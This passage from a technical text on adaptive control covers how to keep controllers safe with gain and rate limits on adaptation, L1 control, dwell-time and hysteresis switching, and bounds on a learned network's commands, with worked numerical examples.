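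A gain limit set only for stability leaves no allowance for further delay. For the same loop, Nguyen calculates that a gain of about −4.7 gives a phase margin (the extra lag the loop can take before it oscillates) of 45 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of a tenth of a second. If the outer limit is −4.7 and the inner limit is −4.2, the projection rule of Matsutani and colleagues lets the gain move outwards at full speed as far as −4.2, at about half speed at −4.45, and not at all at −4.7.

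These limits came from the full third-order plant, which the designer of the Rohrs controller is assumed not to know. A real designer would repeat the calculation for the slowest actuator and longest delay they consider possible, and keep the interval that remains.

### How slow is slow enough

Sometimes the interval cannot be so narrow, because the plant varies too much for any small set of gains. Then the speed has to be limited. Write the loop as dx/dt = A(k)x, where x now lists all the plant's internal variables and the matrix A(k) is stable for every allowed k. For each fixed k there is a matrix P(k) such that the energy V = xᵀP(k)x falls at the rate −|x|². When k moves, the energy function itself changes shape, and the rate gains a second term:

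dV/dt = −|x|² + (dk/dt)·xᵀ(dP/dk)x

The slow-variation condition requires the speed of k multiplied by the norm of dP/dk (the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector) to stay below 1 throughout the set. If it holds, V keeps falling. Near the edge of stability, P changes steeply with k, so the permitted speed shrinks towards zero.

For the Rohrs plant there is an energy function simple enough to write out. Let v be dy/dt and q be d²y/dt² + 31v, and take

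V = ½(q + 29y)² + 115v² + cyv + ½(31c + 6670)y²

Differentiating it and substituting the plant equation gives

dV/dt = −29c·y² − (7130 − c)v² + (dc/dt)(15.5y² + yv)

For ky between −15 and 0, c lies between 229 and 7,099, so the first two terms are never positive. The last term pushes V up mainly when c rises, which happens when the feedback gets stronger. Checking the extreme cases shows that V keeps falling as long as ky moves away from zero at no more than 0.9 per second, or back towards zero at no more than 13 per second. A rate limit could therefore allow the feedback to weaken faster than it strengthens.

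This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the plant may tolerate faster changes than the calculation allows. The cap would have been active in much of the Rohrs runs, since with γ = 1, an error of 1 and an output of 1 already produce an adaptation speed of 1 per second. Under the cap, a move from −1 to −15 would take over 15 seconds.

Few projects derive their speed limits this way. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe US Air Force and Boeing flight tests in the late 1990s in which engineers scheduled the adaptation gain by flight condition and chose each value by running many randomised simulations. Simulation can find a better gain than a conservative theorem, but the result holds only for the simulated conditions.

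### What averaging adds

The slow-variation condition keeps the loop stable while the parameters move, but it does not show whether they move in a useful direction. Averaging determines this from the mean of eφ over time, computed with the parameters frozen and the loop settled into its steady motion. For a small enough γ, the real parameters stay within a distance proportional to γ of the path predicted from this mean, over a time proportional to 1/γ.

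On the Rohrs plant, hold ky at its starting value of −0.65 and let only kr adapt, under a sinusoidal command of amplitude R. The averaged law is

dkr/dt = −(γR²/2)(kr·T − M)

where T is the in-phase part of the loop's response at that frequency and M is the in-phase part of the reference model's. As with the MIT rule, the parameter settles (here at M/T) only while the loop's lag stays below 90 degrees. The plant equation puts that limit at 4.1 radians per second.

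Rohrs and colleagues reported no instability in their run with a command at 8 radians per second. When Hovakimyan and colleagues reproduced it, the gains briefly entered the range where the loop is unstable, and the output showed a burst. That fits the averaged law, although ky was also changing.

The remedy is to adapt only on slow signals. Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the error alone makes the problem worse, because the filter adds lag. If the same filter acts on both the error and the signal it multiplies, the phase difference between them is unchanged and the high-frequency part drops out of their average product. A filter that cuts off at about 3 radians per second would limit the adaptation of kr to frequencies at which it can adapt correctly.

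### When to stop learning

To follow Åström's advice not to fit a model to bad data, an engineer needs a number that distinguishes good data from bad. For the computer-controlled tank that suffered from bursting, which has two unknowns, α and β, the sums of y², yu and u² over the last ten minutes form a two-by-two matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix measures how much information the data contain about the combination of α and β that they determine least well, and it is zero when the tank stays at a steady 60 °C.

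Suppose random disturbances move the temperature by about 0.1 degrees each minute. The typical error in the worst-determined combination, which is almost entirely β, is then 0.1 divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. An engineer who wants β to within 0.1 would allow learning only while the eigenvalue is above 1. Moving the set point by 0.16 degrees to either side every minute is enough to reach that level. With 0.2 degrees, the eigenvalue is 1.6 and β is accurate to about 0.08. An error of that size would leave the estimate well away from 0.25, the value at which the tank started to swing. In this plant, the test signal disturbs the temperature far less than a burst does.

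Some plants cannot accept a test signal, and if the gate keeps learning off, the controller does not adapt to the scale that continues to build up on the heater. The matrix should also use the same filtered signals as the update law. Otherwise, the gate would open for the fast sinusoid that destabilised the Rohrs loop.

### Redesigning in safe steps

Some adaptive controllers collect data, fit a new model, and compute a new controller from it, instead of adjusting a gain continuously. The danger is that the model may fit only under the controller that was running when the data were collected, so the size of each redesign should be limited.

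The gap metric provides a suitable measure of distance, for plants and for controllers alike. Two plants are close if they behave similarly in feedback loops, however different they look otherwise. For two constant gains k₁ and k₂ the distance is

|k₂ − k₁| / √((1 + k₁²)(1 + k₂²))

and it always lies between 0 and 1 for positive gains. For plants, the same formula applies at each frequency, and the largest value counts (with a side condition that rules out some unstable cases). A loop also has a stability margin on the same scale. If the margin, taken as an angle whose sine it is, exceeds the sum of the angles for the change of controller and the error in the model, the new loop is stable.

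The two plants from the previous section, 1/(s + 1) and the same plant with two extra lags of 0.03 seconds, are hard to tell apart. The gap between them is 0.056, or 3.2 degrees. With a gain of 1, the simple model has a margin of 0.707, or 45 degrees. Subtracting the gap leaves 41.8 degrees for the change of controller, which a step in gain from 1 to about 17 uses up. The rule therefore excludes a jump to 100. The true plant, with the extra lags, goes unstable at a gain of 71, so the rule is cautious by a factor of four, but it gives a safe limit using only the model and an error bound.

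After such a step, the missing lags show up more clearly, so the engineer collects new data under the new gain, fits a new model, and uses it to work out the next step. Engineers call this the windsurfing approach, after the way a beginner starts with a small sail in light wind and moves up as skill grows. The process ends when the margin is too small for another step. Its weak point is the error bound, which nobody can determine with complete confidence from the data collected so far. The distances also depend on the units of input and output, so a careless choice of scale can make a dangerous change look small.

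### Fast adaptation behind a filter

L1 adaptive control, developed by Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others since the mid-2000s, lets the estimates change as fast as the computer allows and limits the command instead. It differs in this from the methods above, which assume that fast adaptation is the danger.

The plant dx/dt = −x + u + σ, where σ is an unknown disturbance, illustrates why faster adaptation reduces tolerance to delay. An ordinary adaptive controller estimates σ and subtracts the estimate from its command. In this simple case, the result is an integrator with gain Γ, the adaptation gain. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* uses the analogy with an integrator to show that a higher adaptation gain reduces the phase margin. The tolerable delay is close to 1/Γ, or about 0.1 seconds at Γ = 10 and 0.001 seconds at Γ = 1,000.

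An L1 controller runs a predictor, which is a copy of the plant model, and corrects its estimate of σ from the difference between predicted and measured output. The estimate passes through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator. Hovakimyan and colleagues show that with a filter of bandwidth ω and very fast adaptation, the loop behaves like ω/s, which has a phase margin of 90 degrees. The tolerable delay is therefore π/(2ω), as in the shower example, and no longer depends on Γ. The gain margin is a factor of two.

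The controller cannot cancel anything faster than the filter's bandwidth. If the unknown term is θx instead of σ, the proof requires the size of θ to stay below a limit that depends on the filter. For this plant the limit is 2 with a bandwidth of 2 radians per second, and about 6.5 with a bandwidth of 10. The wider filter also cuts the tolerable delay from 0.79 seconds to 0.16 (both for θ = 0). Engineers therefore still have to compromise between performance and robustness, but they do so through the choice of a linear filter, which they can analyse with ordinary methods. On the Rohrs plant, with an adaptation gain of 1,000 and projection on every estimate, Hovakimyan and colleagues found that the output and estimates stayed bounded for both sinusoidal commands, and that the responses to steps of 1, 2 and 3 had the same shape.

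Critics ask what is left of the adaptation. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, prove that the answer is very little, and in one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let the plant be dx/dt = −ax + u − θx, with a chosen by the designer and θ unknown. The filtered command obeys

du/dt = −k(u − θ̂x)

where θ̂ is the estimate and k is now the filter's bandwidth. The plant equation says that u − θx equals dx/dt + ax. Substituting this gives

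du/dt = −k(dx/dt + ax) + k(θ̂ − θ)x

Without the last term, this is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common fixed controller in industry, with gains k and ka that the designer knows. Adaptation contributes only the last term. Ortega and Panteley show that this term decays to zero whenever the signals stay bounded, and that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller fails too. They think the method succeeds in practice because it behaves like a good PI controller.

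A second criticism came from Ioannou, Annaswamy and others, whose paper *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014) analyses a simple plant and concludes that the filter worsens performance and robustness. Hovakimyan's group replied on its University of Illinois website that the claims about L1 control were "still plainly wrong". *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) defends L1 control on technical grounds. It argues that critics who find a loss of robustness have analysed an ordinary adaptive controller with a filter at its input, whereas in L1 control the filter sits elsewhere and the predictor is part of the design. The group's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* says the main contribution is separating estimation from control, with a delay margin that persists under fast adaptation.

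The argument about the filter's position is a fair reply to the second attack. It doesn't answer Ortega and Panteley, whose equations include the predictor and feed it the filtered command, and whose identity holds for any estimator. Hovakimyan and colleagues themselves derive a limiting controller that needs no knowledge of the unknown parameters. The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their tone suggests, but disagree about whether a method that converges to a fixed controller should be called adaptive. The proof covers only plants with constant parameters, a known input gain and every internal variable measured, and it describes what the controller converges to more than how it behaves in the first second after a fault.

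The near-equivalence is partly an advantage for safety engineers, because a loop that behaves like a fixed one is easier to certify. Before adopting an L1 controller, engineers can also build the PI controller it approximates and test both with the same faults. If the two perform alike, the PI controller is the better choice because it is simpler.

### Building safety into the update law

The laws so far are designed for tracking, and they keep the plant safe only if good tracking is enough to do so. Newer work derives the update from the safety requirement. Let h(x) be a function that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the boundary, such as 75 minus the tank's temperature. The controller uses its current estimate to keep h from falling too fast, and the update moves the estimate in whatever direction protects h against the estimation error.

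In the standard version, the proof holds only if the plant starts far enough inside the safe set. The initial value of h must be at least the squared parameter error divided by twice the adaptation gain. If the parameter may be off by as much as 2 and h starts at 0.5, the gain must be at least 4. A plant that starts near the boundary with a poor estimate needs a very high gain, which causes other problems.

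*High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems* (Mirtaba and Cohen, 2026) avoids this problem by using two estimates. The first adapts with the high gain Γ that the starting condition requires. The second follows the first through a low-pass filter of bandwidth βΓ, and the controller uses only the second. For a single parameter, the paper's theorem requires βΓ to be at least α, the rate at which the controller lets the plant approach the boundary. With Γ = 4 and α = 1, β can be as low as 0.25. A slow filter gives the controller an outdated estimate, so the safety condition includes an extra margin proportional to 2/β, which makes the controller steer away from the boundary earlier and harder.

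The method resembles L1 control, except that the filter acts on the estimate. The compromise shifts again, this time from adaptation speed to actuator effort. The theorem assumes that the plant matches its model apart from the unknown parameters, that a bound on the parameter error is available (projection can supply one), and that the actuators can deliver whatever control effort the safety condition requires. Mirtaba and Cohen extend the method to robot arms and test it in simulation, but they don't prove anything about a Rohrs-type plant with hidden fast dynamics.

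### Sudden faults

The most serious objection to slow adaptation is that it acts too late. Hovakimyan and colleagues raise this objection for aircraft. After a failure, the flight control system has to keep the aircraft within the range of angles for which wind-tunnel data exist. Outside that range, the models are extrapolations, pilots may not have suitable training, and the controls may no longer be effective enough.

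There is a fairly sharp line between faults that rate-limited adaptation can handle and faults that it cannot. Suppose a fault makes the deviation in a first-order loop grow at a rate of Δ per second, and adaptation lowers this rate by v every second. The deviation then grows for Δ/v seconds, by a total factor of e^(Δ²/2v). With v = 0.9, the value permitted on the Rohrs plant, a fault with Δ = 1 multiplies the deviation by 1.7, which most plants would survive. Because the factor grows exponentially with Δ², it reaches 9 at Δ = 2 and 148 at Δ = 3.

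There is some reason to raise the limit on adaptation speed after a fault, because a violent transient excites the plant far better than steady flight and so provides better data. But the fault may also have changed the dynamics that determine which gains are stable. If damage doubles the time the Rohrs actuator takes to respond, the lowest stable gain moves from −17 to −9.6. A controller that was adapting safely between −15 and 0 could then reach an unstable gain however slowly it adapted, while one limited to gains no lower than −4.7 would still have a margin.

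Rate-limited adaptation therefore suits wear, fouling, changing loads and mild damage. For large, foreseeable faults, switching to a controller prepared in advance is safer. The switch takes a fraction of a second and requires correctly identifying the fault, but not accurately estimating the new dynamics.

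## Setting a minimum time between controller switches

Switching between prepared controllers can itself cause instability, depending on when the switches happen. In addition to the gap metric's limit on how different the next controller may be, a dwell time limits how soon it may take over.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Take a plant whose state is a pair of numbers, x and y, and give it two controllers. Under controller 1 the closed loop obeys

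dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

and under controller 2 it obeys

dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y

In matrix form these are A1 = [−1 10; −100 −1] and A2 = [−1 100; −10 −1]. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i, so under either controller the state spirals in to zero, circling about five times and shrinking by 63 per cent each second. Controller 1's spiral is stretched vertically by a ratio of about three to one, and controller 2's is stretched horizontally by the same ratio.

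Suppose the state starts at x = 1, y = 0 under controller 1. A quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds and brings the state to y = −3.0, at the tip of the tall ellipse. The system then switches to controller 2, and the next quarter turn brings the state to x = −9.0, at the tip of the wide ellipse. Each further switch at this interval triples the state. After one second and twenty switches, the state is more than three billion times its original size. This is the worst starting point, but nearly every other one leads to the same growth.

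TalTech's lecture slides *Stability of Hybrid Systems* use this pair of controllers under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable". In the slides, the position of the state triggers each switch, rather than a clock. Controller 1 acts when x and y have opposite signs, and controller 2 acts when they have the same sign. The state grows under this rule, but swapping the two regions makes it shrink to 0.3 of its size with each quarter turn. The controllers and the rate of switching are the same in both versions.

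When a clock times the switches, a longer interval is not always safer. A switch every 0.1 seconds, or half a turn, does no harm. A switch every 1.1425 seconds is slightly unstable again, with growth of 0.9 per cent per switch. Testing a few switching rates in simulation is therefore poor evidence that the rates in between are safe.

### The dwell-time bound

A bound that covers every interval above a certain length needs one energy function for each loop. For this pair, suitable ones are

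V1 = 10x² + y² and V2 = x² + 10y²

The derivative of V1 along loop 1 is exactly −2V1, and the derivative of V2 along loop 2 is exactly −2V2. The general notation for the decay rate is 2λ0, so λ0 = 1 here. The state doesn't jump at a switch, but the function used to measure its energy changes. Neither function is ever more than ten times the other, so a switch multiplies the measured energy by at most μ = 10.

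Now follow the energy from just after one switch to just after the next, τ seconds later. It first shrinks by e^(−2λ0τ) and then rises by at most μ. The product is below 1 whenever

τ > ln(μ)/(2λ0)

For this pair the bound is ln(10)/2, or about 1.15 seconds. With a dwell time of 1.5 seconds, the energy at least halves from each switch to the next. The bound is almost exact here, since switching every 1.1425 seconds is unstable.

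The idea of giving each loop its own function goes back to the early 1990s. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) used it without setting a minimum time between switches. Whenever a loop comes back into use, its function must be lower than when that loop was last switched out. A system that always meets this condition is stable, although the condition alone doesn't prove that it settles. In the unstable sequence above, V1 is 9.05 when controller 1 is switched out and about 820 when it returns a twentieth of a second later, so Branicky's rule would forbid the return. It would allow a return after about 0.1 seconds, when the state has made half a turn and V1 has dropped to 7.4. A rule based on the state can thus permit switching ten times as fast as the dwell time does, but the supervisor has to measure the whole state accurately.

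### Average dwell time

A fixed dwell time is a nuisance when a supervisor picks the wrong controller, because the mistake then has to stay in place until the time is up. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed the rule so that a few switches may come in quick succession. They require the number of switches N between any two times s and t to satisfy

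N ≤ N0 + (t − s)/τa

Here τa is the average dwell time and N0 is the chatter bound. With τa = 2 seconds and N0 = 5, a supervisor may make up to ten switches in any ten seconds, and five of them may fall within a quarter of a second. Setting N0 = 1 gives the ordinary dwell time condition.

Their theorem covers any closed and bounded set of linear loops that all decay faster than some rate λ0. For every slower rate λ there is a finite average dwell time beyond which the switched system decays at rate λ, whatever the chatter bound. The proof takes a few lines once the energy functions are available. Over t seconds the energy decays by e^(−2λ0t) in total, and N switches raise it by at most μ^N. Substituting the limit on N gives

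V(t) ≤ μ^N0 · e^(−(2λ0 − ln(μ)/τa)t) · V(0)

The exponent is negative when τa exceeds ln(μ)/(2λ0), the same threshold as before. For the state to decay at rate λ, τa must be at least ln(μ)/(2(λ0 − λ)).

The chatter bound N0 does not appear in the stability condition, but engineers can't ignore it because it remains in the factor μ^N0. In the example, five switches at the worst moments give six quarter turns and multiply the state by about 740 within 0.3 seconds. If switching then continues at one every 2 seconds, the bound takes 16 seconds to return to the starting size. A plant that could withstand only a tenfold swing would need N0 = 1. Engineers should therefore choose N0 based on the peaks the plant can tolerate and τa based on the decay rates.

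### How much of the bound is necessary

In *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, Andersen and Hafstein compute the bound by searching for good energy functions. For one test pair, A1 = [−1 −1; 1 −1] and A2 = [−1 −10; 0.1 −1], elliptical functions like those above again give μ = 10 and λ0 = 1, so the formula again gives 1.15 seconds. An earlier search method, also restricted to quadratic functions, gave 17 seconds. When Andersen and Hafstein allowed functions made of flat pieces, their search found one that decreases under both loops, so this pair needs no minimum dwell time.

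The two pairs differ in how fast they turn. In the unstable example, the state shrinks by only 5 per cent during a quarter turn, so the stretching outweighs the shrinking. In Andersen and Hafstein's pair, a quarter turn takes 1.6 seconds and the state shrinks by 79 per cent. The numbers μ and λ0 don't measure turning speed, so the formula doesn't account for this difference. Better functions don't always shorten the required time. Both kinds of function gave about 3.5 seconds for another of Andersen and Hafstein's pairs, but for a system with three variables, the functions made of flat pieces cut the required time from 8.0 seconds to 3.0.

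Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that a system must have functions of the kind the method looks for if it is stable in a particular sense. For every possible switching pattern, the state must obey a bound that decays with time and rises by a fixed factor at each switch. For that kind of stability, the conservatism comes entirely from searching too small a class of functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary stability under every chatter bound implies this kind of stability.

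For a fixed dwell time, engineers have a sharper test. Instead of assuming the worst jump in energy, it follows the actual motion over the dwell and compares the energy after it with the energy before. This often gives a much shorter dwell time, which invites a mistake. Della Rossa and Tanwani demonstrate it with the loops

A1 = [−0.1 1; −2 −0.1] and A2 = [−0.03 1; −1 −0.03]

The sharper test proves that a dwell time of 2.1 seconds is safe. If the system alternates between 1.11 seconds of loop 1 and 4.71 seconds of loop 2, the average dwell time is 2.9 seconds and the chatter bound is only 2. Yet the state grows by about 10 per cent every cycle, because the long stay in loop 2 doesn't make up for the short one in loop 1. Loop 1 stretches the state by a factor of 1.41 in a quarter turn, loop 2 then carries it three-quarters of a turn back to where loop 1 will stretch it again, and the decay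 over the whole cycle is only 22 per cent.

For these loops, calculating by hand with the μ and λ0 formula gives 5.8 seconds, and Della Rossa and Tanwani's numerical search lowers this to 5.5. That figure is also safe as an average time between switches. Any dwell time derived from μ and λ0 can be used as an average, because the same proof covers both uses. A dwell time from the sharper test, or from simulations with evenly spaced switches, needs a new proof before it can be used as an average.

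### How a supervisor chooses a controller

A dwell time limits when a switch may happen, but something still has to choose the next controller. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, describe the usual arrangement. Each candidate controller comes with the plant model it was designed for, and while the plant runs, an estimator for each model predicts the output. The supervisor keeps a running score π of each model's squared prediction error e²:

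dπ/dt = −2λπ + e²

The constant λ sets how quickly old errors lose weight, and a small constant ε added to every score keeps the scores away from zero. The supervisor then connects the controller whose model has the lowest score, as though that model were correct.

If it always followed the lowest score exactly, sensor noise could make it flip back and forth between two models that fit about equally well. A fixed dwell time prevents this. So does hysteresis, which requires a rival to be better by a set margin before a switch. In the scale-independent version, the supervisor switches only when

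(1 + h) × (lowest score) ≤ (score of the current model)

Because the rule compares ratios, multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the result, and one value of h works for both large and small errors. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, notes that designers can also combine hysteresis with a dwell time. It warns that a disturbance at the output can trigger a switch to a worse controller. It also warns that too short a dwell time risks instability, while too long a dwell time slows the system's response.

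Hysteresis sets no minimum time between switches, but it does limit their average rate. To see why, multiply all the scores by e^(2λt). The scaled scores can only rise, and the supervisor's choices stay the same. Suppose there are m controllers. Every time the supervisor picks one and later drops it, that controller's scaled score must have grown by a factor of at least 1 + h in between. After N switches, some controller has been through this roughly N/m times, so its score has grown by about (1 + h)^(N/m). But when the supervisor last picked it, its score was the lowest, and so no higher than that of the correct model, whose scaled score grows no faster than a constant times e^(2λt). Taking logarithms gives an average dwell time of

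τa = ln(1 + h)/(2λm)

Suppose that the supervisor switches among loops with μ = 10 and λ0 = 1, as in the first example. Hespanha and Morse's stability argument then needs the switched system to decay slightly faster than the scores' own rate λ, which raises the required average a little above 1.15 seconds. The hysteresis constant follows from the formula:

| Controllers m | λ (per second) | Fading time of old errors | Average dwell time needed | Hysteresis constant h |
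|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 10 s | 1.21 s | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 s | 1.28 s | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 s | 2.30 s | 99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 s | 1.28 s | 11.9 |

With two controllers and a five-second memory, a rival takes over only if its score is at least about 40 per cent lower than the active controller's, which is reasonable. With a one-second memory, its score would have to be one-hundredth as large, and the supervisor would hardly ever switch. Adding candidate controllers also increases the required difference. Hespanha and colleagues ease that problem by dividing a continuous range of plants into a few subsets, with one controller for each. The supervisor can then compare any number of models, while m is only the number of subsets.

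Before Hespanha and Morse, proofs about hysteresis mostly relied on showing that switching eventually stops, but noise usually keeps it going. Their proof allows switching to continue forever and still shows that every signal stays bounded. The bound on the signals can be enormous, however. The chatter bound, N0, contains the logarithm of a ratio that grows with the noise and the initial errors. For two controllers and h = 0.67, a ratio of 100 gives N0 = 21, and with μ = 10 the theory then allows the state to grow by a factor of 10¹¹. A real plant would come nowhere near this, since every switch would have to fall at the worst moment, but peaks still need a separate check.

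### When the best-fitting model has the wrong controller

That proof assumes that one of the models is right or nearly right. If none is, a supervisor can keep using a controller that destabilises the plant even though a good one is available.

A version of the computer-controlled tank is enough to show this. Let y be the deviation from the set point and u the change in heater command, with the true behaviour

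y(next) = 0.9y + u

The supervisor has two inaccurate models. The weak-heater model, 0.98y + 0.2u, uses the drifted estimates from the bursting example, and its controller has the unstable gain of 2.4 that resulted from them. The strong-heater model is 0.9y + 2u, and its controller has a gain of 0.2. This gain is stable on the true tank because it multiplies a deviation by 0.7 each minute.

Suppose the weak-heater controller, with its gain of 2.4, is connected and the tank is 1 degree too warm. A minute later the tank is 1.5 degrees too cold. The weak-heater model predicted 0.5 degrees too warm, an error of 2.0, and the strong-heater model predicted 3.9 degrees too cold, an error of 2.4. The weak-heater model fits better, so the supervisor keeps its controller, both now and at every later step as the swings grow. If the strong-heater controller had been connected first, the error would have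 been 0.24 for the weak-heater model and 0.20 for the strong-heater model, and the supervisor would have kept the strong-heater controller. Each controller produces data that its own model fits better, so the supervisor keeps whichever controller was connected first.

Stefanovic and Safonov (2008), in *Safe Adaptive Switching Control*, call this model-mismatch instability. Adding a third model close to 0.9y + u would prevent it in the tank, but a designer can't always cover every plant that might turn up. They instead score the controllers with a cost function that must reveal any instability in the connected loop. A score based on how far the temperature has swung would soon count against the gain of 2.4, even if its model fit better than the other. The book *Safe Adaptive Control* develops this into a design procedure that needs only one stabilising controller somewhere in the set. That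 is much weaker than assuming an accurate model, but it is still an assumption about a plant that isn't fully known.

Even a sound score can take a long time to expose a destabilising controller. Unfalsified control, one family of such methods, rejects a controller only when the data contradict its promised performance. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) show that it can keep a destabilising controller connected for a long period. One reason, according to Baldi and Ioannou, is that the data contain no sign of the unstable part of the motion if nothing excites it. In a loop whose deviations grow by 1 per cent a minute, a disturbance of a thousandth of a degree takes almost twelve hours to reach 1 degree, and sensor noise would hide it for much of that time.

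Some of the theory now allows for this. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, treat sets in which some loops are unstable, and limit both the number of switches and the time spent in those loops. If the energy decays at rate a in the stable loops and grows at rate g in the unstable ones, and the unstable ones are active for at most a fraction η of the time in the long run, then the system is stable when

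(1 + g/a)η + ln(μ)/(a·τa) < 1

With μ = 10, a = 2 and g = 1, spending a fifth of the time on bad controllers raises the necessary average dwell time from 1.15 to about 1.65 seconds. If the system spends two-thirds of the time on them, no dwell time is long enough. A designer therefore needs some guarantee on η to use the condition, and a supervisor that selects by model fit doesn't provide one.

### Nonlinear plants and controllers with different targets

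In a linear plant, a wrong controller can do only a limited amount of damage during one dwell. If the deviation grows at a rate of 1 per second, it is 3.2 times as large after 1.15 seconds. A nonlinear plant has no such limit. Suppose that the wrong controller leaves the loop

dx/dt = x² − x

A deviation that starts below 1 dies away, but one that starts at 2 becomes infinite after ln 2, or 0.69 seconds. A dwell time of 1.15 seconds would not allow the next switch until well after that. A deviation that starts at 10 becomes infinite in a tenth of a second, and larger ones take even less time, so no fixed dwell time is short enough for every case. A real plant would break or hit a limit before its deviation became infinite, but the dwell time would still block a switch that could have prevented this.

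For this reason, most switching schemes for nonlinear plants use hysteresis, as Hespanha and Morse point out. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) compares hysteresis and dwell-time supervisors on such plants. A hysteresis supervisor can switch as soon as the output crosses a threshold, whereas under a dwell-time supervisor the output can travel well past the threshold first. But if the dwell time depends on the output in a well-chosen way, the dwell-time supervisor has stability properties that the hysteresis version lacks. Designers may also exempt emergency switches to a fallback controller from the dwell time, but they then have to account for those switches separately.

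All the bounds so far assume that the controllers would bring the plant to rest at the same point, but often they would not. Under the cold leak, for example, the tank settles 1 degree too cold at a gain of 0.4 but 0.6 degrees too cold at 0.7, so each switch starts the temperature moving again. Veer and Poulakakis (2018), in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*, study this case because a walking robot has a different steady motion for each gait. They prove that with a long enough average dwell time, the state ends up inside a bounded region containing all the resting points. The region does not shrink to a point even without disturbances, and a state that starts inside it may leave temporarily before returning for good.

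A longer dwell time can make the remaining motion larger. Suppose one controller drives the tank toward 58 °C and another toward 62 °C, each closing the gap at a rate of 0.5 per minute, in proportion to the gap, and ignore the delay. Switching every minute keeps the temperature within half a degree of 60 °C. Switching every five minutes lets it swing 1.7 degrees to either side, because each controller has time to bring the tank most of the way to its target. If that swing is too large, the remedy is to bring the targets closer together, for instance by adding integral action so that a steady leak no longer shifts them.

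## Limiting the output and the gain of a learned component

Limits on adaptation and switching restrict how a controller changes. Engineers can also restrict what it sends to the plant by clamping the total command between two values, clamping only the correction that a network adds to a baseline controller, or capping how fast the command may change. These three limits require no knowledge of the network's internals. A fourth limit, on the network's slope (how much its output changes for a given change in input), does require that knowledge.

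### A bounded command can still lose the plant

The limits differ most on a plant that is unstable on its own, such as

dx/dt = x + u

with time in seconds. Without control, any deviation doubles every 0.69 seconds. Suppose a network chooses u and a clamp keeps it between −1 and 1. Once x reaches 1, the strongest correction, u = −1, only just cancels the growth, so no controller can bring x back. A faulty network that sends +1 from rest gets the plant there in 0.69 seconds, and every command it sends on the way is within limits. So a bounded output does not imply a stable plant.

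A tighter clamp gives the fallback controller no extra time if it limits both the network and the fallback. With commands limited to 0.5, the network pushes half as hard, but the point of no return moves in to x = 0.5, so the system still reaches it in 0.69 seconds. The table shows how long a fallback controller can wait before taking over if the system starts at rest and the network sends the worst command it can.

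| Limits | Time until recovery is impossible |
|---|---|
| All commands within 1 | 0.69 s |
| All commands within 0.5 | 0.69 s |
| Network within 0.5, fallback within 1 | 1.10 s |
| All commands within 1 and changing by at most 1 per second | 0.59 s |
| Same limits on the network, but no rate limit on the fallback | 1.15 s |
| Baseline u = −3x, plus a network correction within 0.5 | never |

Limiting only the network gives the fallback controller more time to act, but applying the same limit to every command can reduce the time available because it also weakens the fallback controller's response. Engineers should therefore put software limits on the learned component and let the fallback controller use the actuator's full capability.

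A plant that is stable on its own is easier to keep within bounds. The tank loses a tenth of its excess temperature per minute, so any command within 0.5 eventually keeps it within 5 degrees of the set point. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) explain that a stable plant with limited commands stays bounded from any starting state, while an unstable one always has starting states from which no controller can recover it.

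### A bounded correction to a baseline controller

The last row of the table works because the baseline does the stabilising. With u = −3x + d, where d is the network's correction, the plant obeys

dx/dt = −2x + d

If d stays within 0.5, the term −2x outweighs it whenever x is more than 0.25 from zero, so the state ends within 0.25 of zero. This holds whether the network is frozen, still learning or outputting random numbers. It requires only that the clamp works and that the baseline stabilises the plant.

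The actuator's limit determines how large the correction may be. If the total command must stay within 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.2 also acts on the plant, no controller can recover from deviations beyond 0.8. With a correction limit of D, the loop settles within (D + 0.2)/2, so D must be below 1.4 to keep the deviation under 0.8. A designer would choose a much smaller D, since a value near 1.4 lets the network hold the plant at a deviation of almost 0.8.

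In loops with delay, an oscillating correction can move the output further than a constant one of the same size. In the tank with a two-minute delay, a baseline gain of 0.4 and a correction limit of 0.5, a constant correction at the limit shifts the temperature by 1 degree. A sinusoidal correction of the same size with a ten-minute period makes it swing 1.5 degrees to either side, and a square wave makes it swing nearly 2. A correction limit should therefore be based on the loop's response to the worst signal, since a network that reacts to temperature could well produce something close to it.

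The bound also limits how much damage the network can compensate for. If damage raises the unstable plant's growth rate from 1 to 4, the plant under baseline control follows dx/dt = x + d, which is unstable, and a correction of 0.5 can't reverse a deviation above 0.5. Giving the network more authority might have saved this plant, but could also have allowed the network to destroy the undamaged one.

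### Rate limits and the lag they add

Limiting how fast a network's output can change keeps the network from exciting bending modes and other fast dynamics. Many actuators already have a rate limit. For example, Gaudio and colleagues simulate an F-16 whose elevator deflects at most 25 degrees in either direction and moves at most 60 degrees per second.

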